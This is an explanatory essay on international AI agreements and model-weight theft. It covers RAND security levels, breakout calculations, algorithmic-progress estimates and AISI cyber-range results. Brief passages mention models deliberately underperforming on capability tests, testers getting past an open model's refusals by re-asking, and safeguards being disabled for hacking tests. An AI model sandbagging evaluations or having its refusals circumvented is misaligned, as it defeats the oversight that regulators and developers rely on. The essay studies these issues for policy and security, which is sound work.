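# Jointly Managed AI Progress as a Response to Stolen Models

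## Model weights, theft and international limits on AI

Jointly managed AI progress is a family of proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence. Governments would limit how capable an AI system anyone may build. They would then raise the limit together, or build more capable systems in an organisation they jointly own, whereas a stricter treaty would freeze the limit. One of several reasons supporters give concerns theft. A spy or a criminal can copy a finished AI model, and the copy loses its value sooner if lawful models keep improving.

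### What a thief gets, and what is still missing

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts these numbers over a huge body of data until the model performs well, which is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research institute RAND, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years to train (a GPU is the kind of chip that trains and runs AI). It also cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The finished weights are a file of several terabytes, which fits on a few consumer hard disks.

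A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights. Building an equally good model without them takes the data, chips and improvements in method that went into the original. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. Computing power cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) for models at the time. Developers find the architecture even harder to protect than the weights because an engineer can memorize it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights anyway. Once the copy is running on the thief's machines, the developer cannot monitor what it does, impose rules on it or recall it.

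Someone who steals a model's weights still lacks much of what an AI company needs, most obviously chips. Running a few copies takes little hardware, but serving millions of users or training a successor takes a great deal. In the summer of 2026, somebody leaked remarks that Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had made to his investors. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, a newsletter item on AI policy, Liang said that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Liang was talking about training a model from scratch, which a thief can skip, but the thief would still need chips to train the next model.

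The thief also lacks the training code and the staff who know why it was written that way. In a later study of what it calls algorithmic insights, RAND describes this know-how as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Stealing the weights alone does not give a thief this know-how, but it is also much harder for the developer to protect than a single file, and a spy who stays inside a company for years may collect a good part of it. The developer also keeps correcting and improving its model after the theft, and the thief gets none of those updates without breaking in again.

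Theft of weights differs from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers and never touches the file.

### Compute, ceilings and breakout

An agreement to limit AI has to define what it limits, and the easiest thing to count is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Large training runs need many chips in buildings that draw a lot of power, so inspectors have something physical to look for.

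The trouble with counting operations is that developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer of them. Effective compute corrects for this. It multiplies the operations actually performed, C, by an efficiency factor a:

E = C × a

Here a is how many times more operations the same result would have required with the methods of a chosen base year. For illustration, if better methods halved the number of operations needed every year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP three years after the base year would count as 8 × 10²⁶. In practice, the factor varies with the task and inspectors cannot measure it directly, so researchers have to estimate it from experiments. Writers also use "effective compute" more loosely, for all the computing power a company has. Transformer puts the effective compute that OpenAI plans to use for its automated research "intern" at about eight times DeepSeek's total.

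A ceiling sets the permitted frontier, which is the most capable AI that the parties allow anyone to build at a given time. The parties can state it in compute, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, does in its draft agreement, or in capability, as a level of performance on agreed tests that no model may exceed. Under a fixed compute ceiling, models can keep improving as training methods improve. With the halving just assumed, 10²⁶ FLOP in the third year produces a model that would once have needed eight times as much compute. A compute ceiling therefore holds capability steady only if the parties keep lowering it or also restrict research into better methods. A capability ceiling accounts for better methods, but testers can apply it only to a model that already exists, and a developer who wants to hide a model's capability can make it do badly on the tests.

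Breakout, a term from nuclear arms control, means leaving or cheating on an agreement and passing its ceiling before the other parties can respond. Theft can shorten the time this takes. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute and a lawful model used 9 × 10²⁵. A state has hidden 16,000 chips from inspectors, as many as Liang could get, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (an assumed round figure), for a total of about 5.5 × 10²³ a day. Starting from nothing, the state needs six months to reach the ceiling, which gives inspectors six months to notice. If it steals the lawful model first, it needs only another 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes about eighteen days.

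Eighteen days is the thief's best case, because without the original data and training recipe, more computation on the finished weights will probably yield less than simple addition suggests. The theft also saves a fixed amount of work, the operations that the lawful developer has already carried out. This is 90 per cent of the work for a state that wants to get just past the ceiling, but only 9 per cent for a state that needs ten times the ceiling before it has a lead worth the risk. In the second case, the remaining work would occupy those 16,000 chips for four and a half years. On compute alone, then, a theft helps most with a small breakout. This calculation changes if the stolen model is itself good at AI research, because it can then help the thief find the better methods that raise *a*.

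### How well developers protect their weights

Discussions of weight security mostly use a scale that RAND introduced in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and compiled 38 ways an attacker might obtain model weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to seizing the building by military force. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and estimated how feasible each method was for each class. Each of the scale's five security levels corresponds to the class of attacker that a system at that level should withstand.

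| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that hinder copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
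| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, limits in hardware on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

The least and most capable attackers differ widely in their chances of success. In its press release for the study, RAND (2024) said, for example, that an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable states might have more than an 80 per cent chance. The experts were judging an attack on an average technology company with only SL1 protection, and they counted it as a success if it brought the attacker a real step closer to the weights, even if the model was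 not stolen.

Defenses become more physical at the upper security levels, and one SL4 measure uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. Copying out a terabyte takes a little over two hours on an ordinary gigabit connection. If the hardware allows no more than a megabyte a second, the same theft takes eleven and a half days and must go undetected throughout. The experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and almost no burden on legitimate work, while others thought them both ineffective and harmful.

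They agreed still less about what it takes to stop a determined state. Opinions ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone to thinking no system could seriously hinder the most capable attackers. RAND concluded that SL5 was not possible in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) presents a first revision of a standard for data centres that could plausibly withstand attackers with "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art". RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) turns the middle level of the scale into 262 specific controls that a company should be able to introduce within six to twelve months.

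The leading laboratories seem not to have been long past SL3, so that last document could still be of use. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below that level, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters, whose account appeared as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, could not independently confirm the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council at the White House and has looked into how both companies guard their systems, said that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's summary of the same report for the Hindustan Times, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

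The better evidence comes from Anthropic itself, which has little to gain from understating its security in public. Gupta writes that in an August risk report, the company acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced methods, and said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. The exact rating may be somewhat off, but it would have to be badly wrong for these models to be safe from a state that wants them, because SL3 by definition covers criminals and insiders but not intelligence services. Rosen also said that better security would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and fewer employees with access, all of which could slow the companies' work on their models.

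The public record of model weight thefts is short. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. In October 2026 Reuters reported on letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for an account of their defences. He warned that a theft by China could instantly wipe out the American lead in AI. The reporter, Alper, noted in the French version of the story, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few cases of malicious actors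 stealing weights are known, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation.

The known cases set only a lower bound on the number of thefts. According to RAND, most intrusions by the best-equipped attackers go on for years before anyone finds them, and many of the national security experts its researchers interviewed said that the public never hears of the vast majority of such operations. A state that had copied a frontier model would also have good reason to keep the theft secret. Khanna's questions were an attempt to find out how many other thefts there have been, if any.

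### The problem with a fixed cap

While developers race each other, newer models overtake a stolen one, and within a few years it is one of many models of its strength. A fixed cap on capability stops this process. A model stolen from just under the cap in 2028 would still be level with the best lawful model in 2035. If the thief improved it at all in a hidden facility, it would surpass everything that law-abiding developers are allowed to build.

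The risk of theft also accumulates the longer the cap lasts. If the chance of a successful theft were 10 per cent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one theft over ten years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Under a fixed cap, the year of the theft hardly matters, because what can be stolen is the same throughout.

Two designs are meant to make stolen models become outdated again without a return to the race. In a joint project, several states own or oversee one organisation that develops frontier AI, and everyone else stays below its level of capability. With a moving ceiling, separate developers continue under a common limit, which governments raise together in agreed steps. Under either design, a stolen model falls behind only if the thief cannot steal the next version too, and a capable state very likely can steal it if defences are at SL3.

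## Why a stolen model loses value when the permitted frontier rises

A stolen model's relative value is how much it is worth to the thief, given how its capability compares with that of the most capable AI others may lawfully build. This value falls as lawful models improve, but not if the cap on their capability stays fixed.

The theft argument for letting the frontier rise under joint control needs three premises:

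- What the thief gains depends mostly on how its model compares with lawful ones.
- The thief improves its copy more slowly than lawful developers improve their models.
- The thief does not get hold of the newer models as well.

If all of them hold, lawful progress wears down the value of a theft even when no inspector ever finds the thief.

The argument in this form is a reconstruction, because the best-known plans rest on other grounds. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized economies because none of them alone can overcome the concentration of chips, talent and models in the United States and China. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario, offered as a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*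 describes that scenario's core, Plan A, as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident that their systems are safe. In these plans, the falling value of stolen models would be a welcome side effect. That effect depends heavily on how fast the parties raise the limit, and there is no settled view on how fast that should be. Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it remains unclear which conditions should determine when an agreement relaxes its limits.

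### The gap in powers of ten

Progress in AI multiplies, so it is easiest to count effective compute in powers of ten. On this scale a gain of 1 means ten times as much, 0.6 means about four times and 0.3 about twice. Let the lawful frontier grow by f a year and the thief's copy by g. The two are level on the day of the theft, and after t years

gap = (f − g) × t

The lawful frontier then has 10^gap times the thief's effective compute. If the gap is negative, the thief is ahead.

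If lawful developers quadruple their effective compute every year (f = 0.6) and the thief doubles its own (g = 0.3), the gap after two years is 0.6, which leaves the thief with a quarter of the lawful frontier's effective compute. Under a fixed cap, f is 0 and the gap is −0.6, so the same thief has four times the effective compute the treaty allows.

The thief has done the same work in both cases and owns the same model, with four times the effective compute of the one it stole. The only difference is how that model compares with the permitted frontier. Any harm the model can do regardless of what other people have is possible under either agreement.

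The parties choose f, or at least an upper limit on it, but they can only influence g, which gives opponents of joint development a good reply. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), combines limits on training compute with a legal ban on research that advances towards superintelligence. To the extent it worked, such a ban would also slow improvement in the thief's methods. If it cut g from 0.3 to 0.1, the thief would be at 1.6 times the cap after two years, and with g at zero the thief would never pass it. The parties can therefore improve the gap by raising f or by lowering g. Raising f helps against theft only if it does not raise g by as much, and most of the uncertainty in the argument is about whether that condition holds.

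The formula also treats the ceiling as rising smoothly, whereas governments would raise it in steps. Suppose they allow a sixteenfold increase every two years, which averages out at f = 0.6, and lawful developers reach each new ceiling at once. A state that steals a model right after an increase passes the ceiling almost immediately, is four times above it after two years, and falls four times behind when the next increase comes. With the same average speed but a doubling every six months, the thief is never more than 1.4 times above the ceiling and stays above it for half a year. Smaller, more frequent steps therefore shorten the time a thief can be ahead.

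### When position matters to the thief

Profit is the clearest example of a gain that depends on how a stolen model compares with others. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, since it lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. He makes an exception for a model that was not publicly available before and offers the best performance for its price. If the frontier rises, a stolen model would soon stop meeting that condition. Much of a stolen model's value in a contest between states also depends on what the other side has. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is worth less if the defenders have already used a newer model to find and fix them. This assumes that the defenders can use the newer model, which may not be the case if a joint project restricts access to it.

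Other gains depend on crossing a threshold. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI lists "capability thresholds that flip deterrence dynamics" separately from the channels that determine how fast an advantage erodes. If a stolen model is good enough to help build a weapon or find a submarine, it can still do so after someone else builds a better model. The premise that a stolen model's value depends on its position relative to the frontier therefore covers much of what a thief might want, especially commercial advantage and strategic lead, but not some of the most harmful uses.

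A stolen model's value also depends on which lawful models it is compared with. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* argues that the real danger is the theft of models that companies still use only internally. Suppose developers wait six months before releasing a new model. With f = 0.6, a thief who steals it on the first day starts with twice the effective compute of any public model, and with g = 0.3, public models take a year to match it.

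### Estimates of how fast the frontier and the thief can move

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper from the research group Forethought, puts the past growth of effective compute at roughly ten times a year, so f for the lawful side is about 1 without any agreement. Forethought assumes that half of recent progress came from more compute and half from better software, meaning algorithms, data and everything else that is not hardware. An agreement with f = 0.6 would be a real slowdown, though progress would still be fast by the standards of any other technology.

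For the thief the relevant number is how fast the compute needed for a given level of capability falls. Researchers disagree about it.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute needed per year | Range | In powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Progress among the most capable models | 6× | 1–50× | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, alternative | Progress among the models with the best algorithms | 9× | 3–40× | 1.0 |
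| MIRI | Catching up with a level that somebody has already reached | 20× | 2–200× | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all stages of training | 10× | 2–50× | 1.0 |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on a single scale of capability. It assumes that a model's capability is C = k log F + b, where F is the training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. It estimates k at an average of 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with one training recipe at several sizes. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which implies that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold, each year. This estimate depends heavily on k. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives fourfold a year,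 while using Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each level of capability, it finds the least compute anyone had used to reach that level and measures how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was 16 times a year, and a weighted average was about 60. Results for single levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000, so the paper settles on 20 as its overall estimate. One check on the method compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer model came out seven and a half months after the older one, took about a tenth of the compute and did better on tests.

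Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of Ho's co-authors, objected in the comments that such scattered results showed the method to be unreliable. He also suspected that two wastefully trained models had driven them. The author reran the numbers without those two and got 44 and 16, and Shah withdrew that part of the criticism. He agreed that the older figure of threefold a year is too low for catching up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* records that, for one particular level of capability, the author predicted a twentyfold fall over the following year and Shah about thirteenfold, which is close given error bars this wide.

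The dispute arises partly because the estimates measure different quantities. Catching up to a level that someone else has reached is easier than getting there first, because one can train on the better model's answers and knows that the level is attainable. Ho and colleagues excluded models they believed were distilled in this way, to isolate better methods, while MIRI included them. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, puts the figure at ten times a year. Its author, who worked on some of the estimates under review, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

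All of these rates are above 0.6, more than double the 0.3 that the worked example gave the thief. If the stolen copy improved tenfold a year while the lawful frontier rose fourfold, the copy would overtake the frontier and be more than six times ahead after two years. This can happen because only lawful developers respect a ceiling set in effective compute. When better methods become known, they have to leave part of the improvement unused, while the thief can use all of it.

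### Why a hidden project would probably be slower

The published rates compare models that developers trained from scratch, one after another. A thief starts with a finished model and can apply new methods to the later stages of training, but must repeat the main run to benefit from better data or a better architecture. The stolen weights would then serve mostly as a teacher for the new model. According to Epoch AI, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but does not give access to higher levels. For example, the essay cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. A thief could run such a copy on far fewer chips, but its capabilities would be roughly those of the stolen model.

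A limited supply of chips also slows progress on a stolen model. Suppose again that a state with 16,000 hidden chips has stolen a model made with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its chips perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations a year. If all of these counted in full, the total compute behind its copy would grow 3.2 times in the first year, 1.7 times in the second and 1.4 times in the third. Hardware alone thus gives an average g of 0.37 over two years, close to the value in the example. The rate keeps falling because a fixed stock of chips adds the same amount each year to a growing total. If the stolen model had been ten times as large, the same chips would have added only 22 per cent in the first year. A small hidden project can therefore add proportionally less to a stolen model if the frontier is higher at the time of the theft.

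How small a covert project would be is a guess. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, but the group's own *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects.

A thief with few chips may also benefit less from new methods. Epoch AI's essay cites an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At 10¹⁵ FLOP the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, 26 times less. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also found innovations that do little until developers use them at scale. If this holds generally, a thief who reads every published paper still gains less from them than a lawful developer with a hundred times the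 hardware. The evidence comes from runs many orders of magnitude smaller than a modern frontier model's, so it supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

### How a rising frontier helps the thief

g would probably differ between a rising frontier and a fixed cap, though the analysis so far has treated it as the same. Under a cap, a thief trying to improve a model stolen from just below the cap has no better model to learn from and no proof that a given approach works. Under a rising frontier, others have already made the improvements the thief is attempting, so the fast catch-up rates become relevant. The thief can query newer lawful models through their public interfaces and train on the answers.

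A modest difference in g between the two cases is enough to remove about half of the rising frontier's advantage, measured in powers of ten. Suppose g is 0.15 under a cap and 0.5 behind a rising frontier. After two years, the thief is at twice the level the cap allows, compared with four times in the simple example. Behind a frontier that rises at 0.6, the thief has fallen back by a factor of only 1.6, compared with four in the example. The rising frontier still gives the better result in relative terms.

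Open research also helps a thief more when lawful developers work under a ceiling. *AI 2040* wants the ideas behind AI to be public while the weights stay secret, so that outsiders can judge what is safe. A covert project can read those ideas too. If lawful developers could use them in full, the gap between the two would change little, but a ceiling prevents that. The plan tries to limit the problem by holding back algorithmic progress and letting most improvement come from additional training compute. This makes sense as a response to theft, since inspectors can count chips but not ideas. As one commenter on *AI 2040* noted, though, an easily achieved algorithmic breakthrough would then have a much larger effect, because so much compute would be available to use it.

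The thief may also use the stolen model to do part of the research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that once AI systems develop AI, stolen models make it more likely that catastrophic capabilities spread. In that case g depends on how good the stolen model is, so a theft from a higher frontier gives the thief a faster start. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be for a project with few chips for experiments.

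### What the lag of open models tells us

The closest thing to a natural experiment is the market for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of the leading ones come from Chinese companies with fewer chips than their American rivals. According to Epoch AI, the best open models of early 2026 trailed the best closed ones by four months on average on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's earlier figure was three months. Its *Open-weight models* gives longer lags in some fields, with six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven for a test of visual reasoning.

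With the frontier growing tenfold a year, four months correspond to about twice the effective compute and seven months to nearly four times. The lag has hardly grown, which should worry supporters of the theft argument. A steady lag means that g equaled f while the leaders were moving as fast as they could. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, scored 148 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months before, with about eleven times the training compute, if Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5 is right.

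But open developers are in a much better position than a thief hiding from inspectors. They can buy or rent chips legally, recruit publicly and earn money from customers. Many of them compete, and the published lag is that of the most successful company. Most importantly, they can keep copying the leading models. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that Chinese models have progressed rapidly partly because they distill American ones. A follower who learns from each new leading model stays at a steady distance even if its own research is slow. The steady lag may therefore reflect g less than the ease of repeated copying. An agreement that restricted access to the newest models, or at least monitored for mass querying, would remove some of this advantage.

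The headline lag also understates how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Measuring the lag in months can also hide a large gap in capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60, against 51 for both.

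But a covert project could also have advantages over open developers. A thief starts with the leader's weights and so has no initial lag, and a government that cheats on an agreement may well have more compute and knowledge than any outside company. On balance, the market figures probably exaggerate how well a small, isolated covert project would keep up, since it would most likely fall behind a frontier that rises fourfold a year. They are a reasonable guide to the risk from a large project with access to the newest lawful models, which might not fall behind at all.

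### Repeated theft

Each new theft resets the gap to zero. If the thief steals a model every s years, the gap never exceeds (f − g) × s. With f = 0.6 and g = 0.3, a theft every six months keeps the gap at or below 0.15, so lawful developers never have more than about 1.4 times the thief's effective compute. Meanwhile, the thief's effective compute rises with the lawful frontier.

| Situation after two years | Thief compared with the lawful frontier | Thief's effective compute compared with the first stolen file |
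|---|---|---|
| Rising frontier, one theft | 4× behind | 4× |
| Rising frontier, a theft every six months | Level to 1.4× behind | 11× to 16× |
| Fixed cap, one theft | 4× ahead | 4× |
| Fixed cap, a theft every six months | 4× ahead | 4× |

Under the fixed cap, the thief gains nothing from stealing again, because its own copy is already better than anything it could steal. Under the rising frontier, stealing again can get it a model with up to sixteen times the effective compute of the first one it stole, which is four times what it could have reached alone. If repeated theft is easy, joint progress still keeps the thief from getting ahead, but it also gives the thief much stronger models. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* similarly concludes that when weights are easy to steal, a state that wins a race does not keep its lead for long.

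Thefts are unlikely to be independent. An intruder who has gotten into a developer's network, or recruited an engineer there, can take the next version the same way. RAND found that the best-equipped attackers often stay undetected for years, so a theft every six months is quite conceivable. If the intruder also takes training code and research notes, g goes up between thefts as well.

Removing an intruder after a theft is well worth doing under a rising frontier, because the stolen copy then starts to fall behind. Under a fixed cap it comes too late, because the first successful theft does nearly all the damage. In the example, the thief falls behind by a factor of four if defenders keep it out for two years after its last success. They can fail occasionally, provided they detect the theft and fix the vulnerability. If g is 0.5 instead of 0.3, the same gap takes six years, and few security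 teams could promise to prevent theft by a determined state for that long.

Each time the permitted frontier rises, the next theft becomes more valuable, so protection that was adequate for one generation of models is not adequate for the next. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that keeping weights from foreign adversaries would take unprecedented security. Because leading developers are at or just below SL3, the weakest of the three premises today is that the thief will fail to steal the newer models. Governments can also do more to strengthen this premise than the other two, by making better security a condition of every increase.

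## What an older stolen model can still do

A model's absolute capability is what it can do, regardless of what newer models can do. If a copy stolen in 2028 can break into a hospital's network, it can still do so in 2035 unless somebody has changed the network. Building better models lowers only the stolen model's relative value, so how much protection this gives depends on what the thief wants the model for.

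A model's rank against other models matters most in contests such as algorithmic trading or a lawsuit, where even a slight lead over an opponent can bring a large reward. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls this zero-sum competition. Other tasks require only a fixed level of skill, such as helping a novice make a dangerous virus or breaking into computers whose owners have not installed the latest fixes.

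The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, similarly distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. Governments can monitor the frontier because few organisations can afford to work there, but any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach every year. She compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

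### A state, a criminal group and a covert project

For a state that wants an advantage over others, how its AI model ranks matters only relative to what its opponent has. If it steals an American model and uses it against a neighbour without access to newer ones, it keeps its advantage for as long as the neighbour lacks that access, however fast frontier models improve elsewhere.

A criminal group doesn't need to beat a particular rival, so it can pick the weakest victims. Suppose, for illustration, that a flaw affects a million computers and owners fix 90% of them within a month. The other 100,000 remain open to attack by a stolen model of any age.

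A stolen model loses its value to criminals once they can download one that is just as good. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. One of the two open models it tested sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with the better of the two models.

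Stealing a frontier model currently gives a criminal group a head start of roughly half a year over using freely available models. The head start may be longer for the hardest skills. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that the open Chinese model Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. An agreement to hold back open models would probably protect more people overall, but it would also make each stolen copy valuable for longer.

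The covert project needs a model that meets a fixed standard, being good enough at AI research to be useful, but it succeeds only if its results catch up with or overtake those of lawful projects. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* describes a point at which AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little compute and help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. A thief with such a model would no longer need experienced research staff, which stealing weights does not normally provide. The paper treats this as speculative and allows that AI may never reach that point.

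If AI does reach the point where it can build its own successors, the age of a stolen copy matters much less. A copy that had passed that point could build them however old it was, while an earlier one could not, even if it was the best model in the world when it was stolen. If the frontier kept rising, lawful developers would have AI that was better at research than the thief's, though the ceiling would limit what they could do with it.

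### Preparing before a capability spreads

Supporters of a rising frontier can reply that defenders with newer models find dangers first and can prepare for them. The argument starts from how AI gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance p as

p = f(i)

where i is the money spent on training compute and f combines the price of chips with the efficiency of algorithms. As f improves, a given performance costs less, which they call the access effect. For example, training a program to classify pictures with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. The same improvement also buys better performance for the same money, which is the performance effect. The biggest spenders can therefore stay ahead even as everyone else reaches levels that were once out of reach.

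A fixed cap on capability stops the performance effect for everyone who obeys it, but the access effect continues. Pilz and colleagues analyse a similar situation in fields where AI is already about as good as it can usefully be, such as reading handwritten digits. The leaders in those fields have little room to improve, and smaller developers catch up. Under a legal cap, too, more and more people would get models as good as the defenders'.

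The largest developers reach new capabilities first, so they are likely to be the first to encounter dangerous ones. Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to warn power grid operators, get the newest bug-finding methods into ordinary security software and plan for recovery after an attack. She suggests lengthening the buffer by modestly delaying the spread of new capabilities and forecasting them earlier.

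*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes adaptation as a repeating cycle of assessing the risks, assessing possible responses, carrying out the best ones and measuring whether they worked. The paper calls a society resilient if it can do this well. Much of this work falls to institutions that don't develop AI, such as hospitals and water companies.

Theft can remove the defenders' head start. If a spy copies a model in the week its training ends, the thief and the defenders start at the same time, and the defenders may not yet know what the model can do. Preparation therefore does little to reduce harm in the first months after such a theft, but it can reduce harm later, when the model is no longer new and defenders have had time to act.

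This defence also depends less on newer models than it might seem. Under a fixed cap, a software company could still search its own code with a model as good as the thief's original copy. Lawful users would also have far more chips than a thief in hiding, and Pilz and colleagues note that large developers near a performance ceiling could still run many more copies for defence. Better models matter more once the thief improves its copy beyond the cap. Toner herself thinks using frontier models to defend against weaker ones works only "to some extent in some cases".

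### Attacks on computer networks

AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and lets AI models attack them without human help. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for two undefended ranges in May 2026, and AISI published results for a much harder range on 1 December.

| Range | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 steps across about 20 machines, an estimated 20 hours of work for a human expert | Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
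| Cooling Tower | A second undefended network, unsolved until then | Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Hardened network with automated protection and no planted route in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of the three OpenAI models tested on Zero Energy, failed, which is the best evidence here for the defensive reply. Someone who had stolen that model would probably also have failed against a network of this kind. Good security can therefore greatly limit what an older copy can do, even though the copy is no less capable than before.

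But the same security failed completely against the next generation of models. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, which almost any criminal group could afford. Each time the frontier advances, the next thief would get a model that takes stronger defences to stop than the last one did.

The test was in some ways easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off an important Windows protection, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models also only had to recover one administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password). AISI had disabled the models' safeguards too, but a thief could try to do the same.

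In other ways the test may understate the danger. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity authority, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

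Defenders don't have long to prepare for each generation. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, measured by how long a human expert would need. Open models trail by four to seven months, or about one to one and a half doublings. AISI's estimate rests on few long tasks, and the newest models at the time were already well above the trend.

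Preparation has the best chance of keeping up in cybersecurity, because a software company can write a fix and send it to every customer over the internet. Defenders can also use frontier models to find weaknesses. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used them to look for mistakes in its cloud systems.

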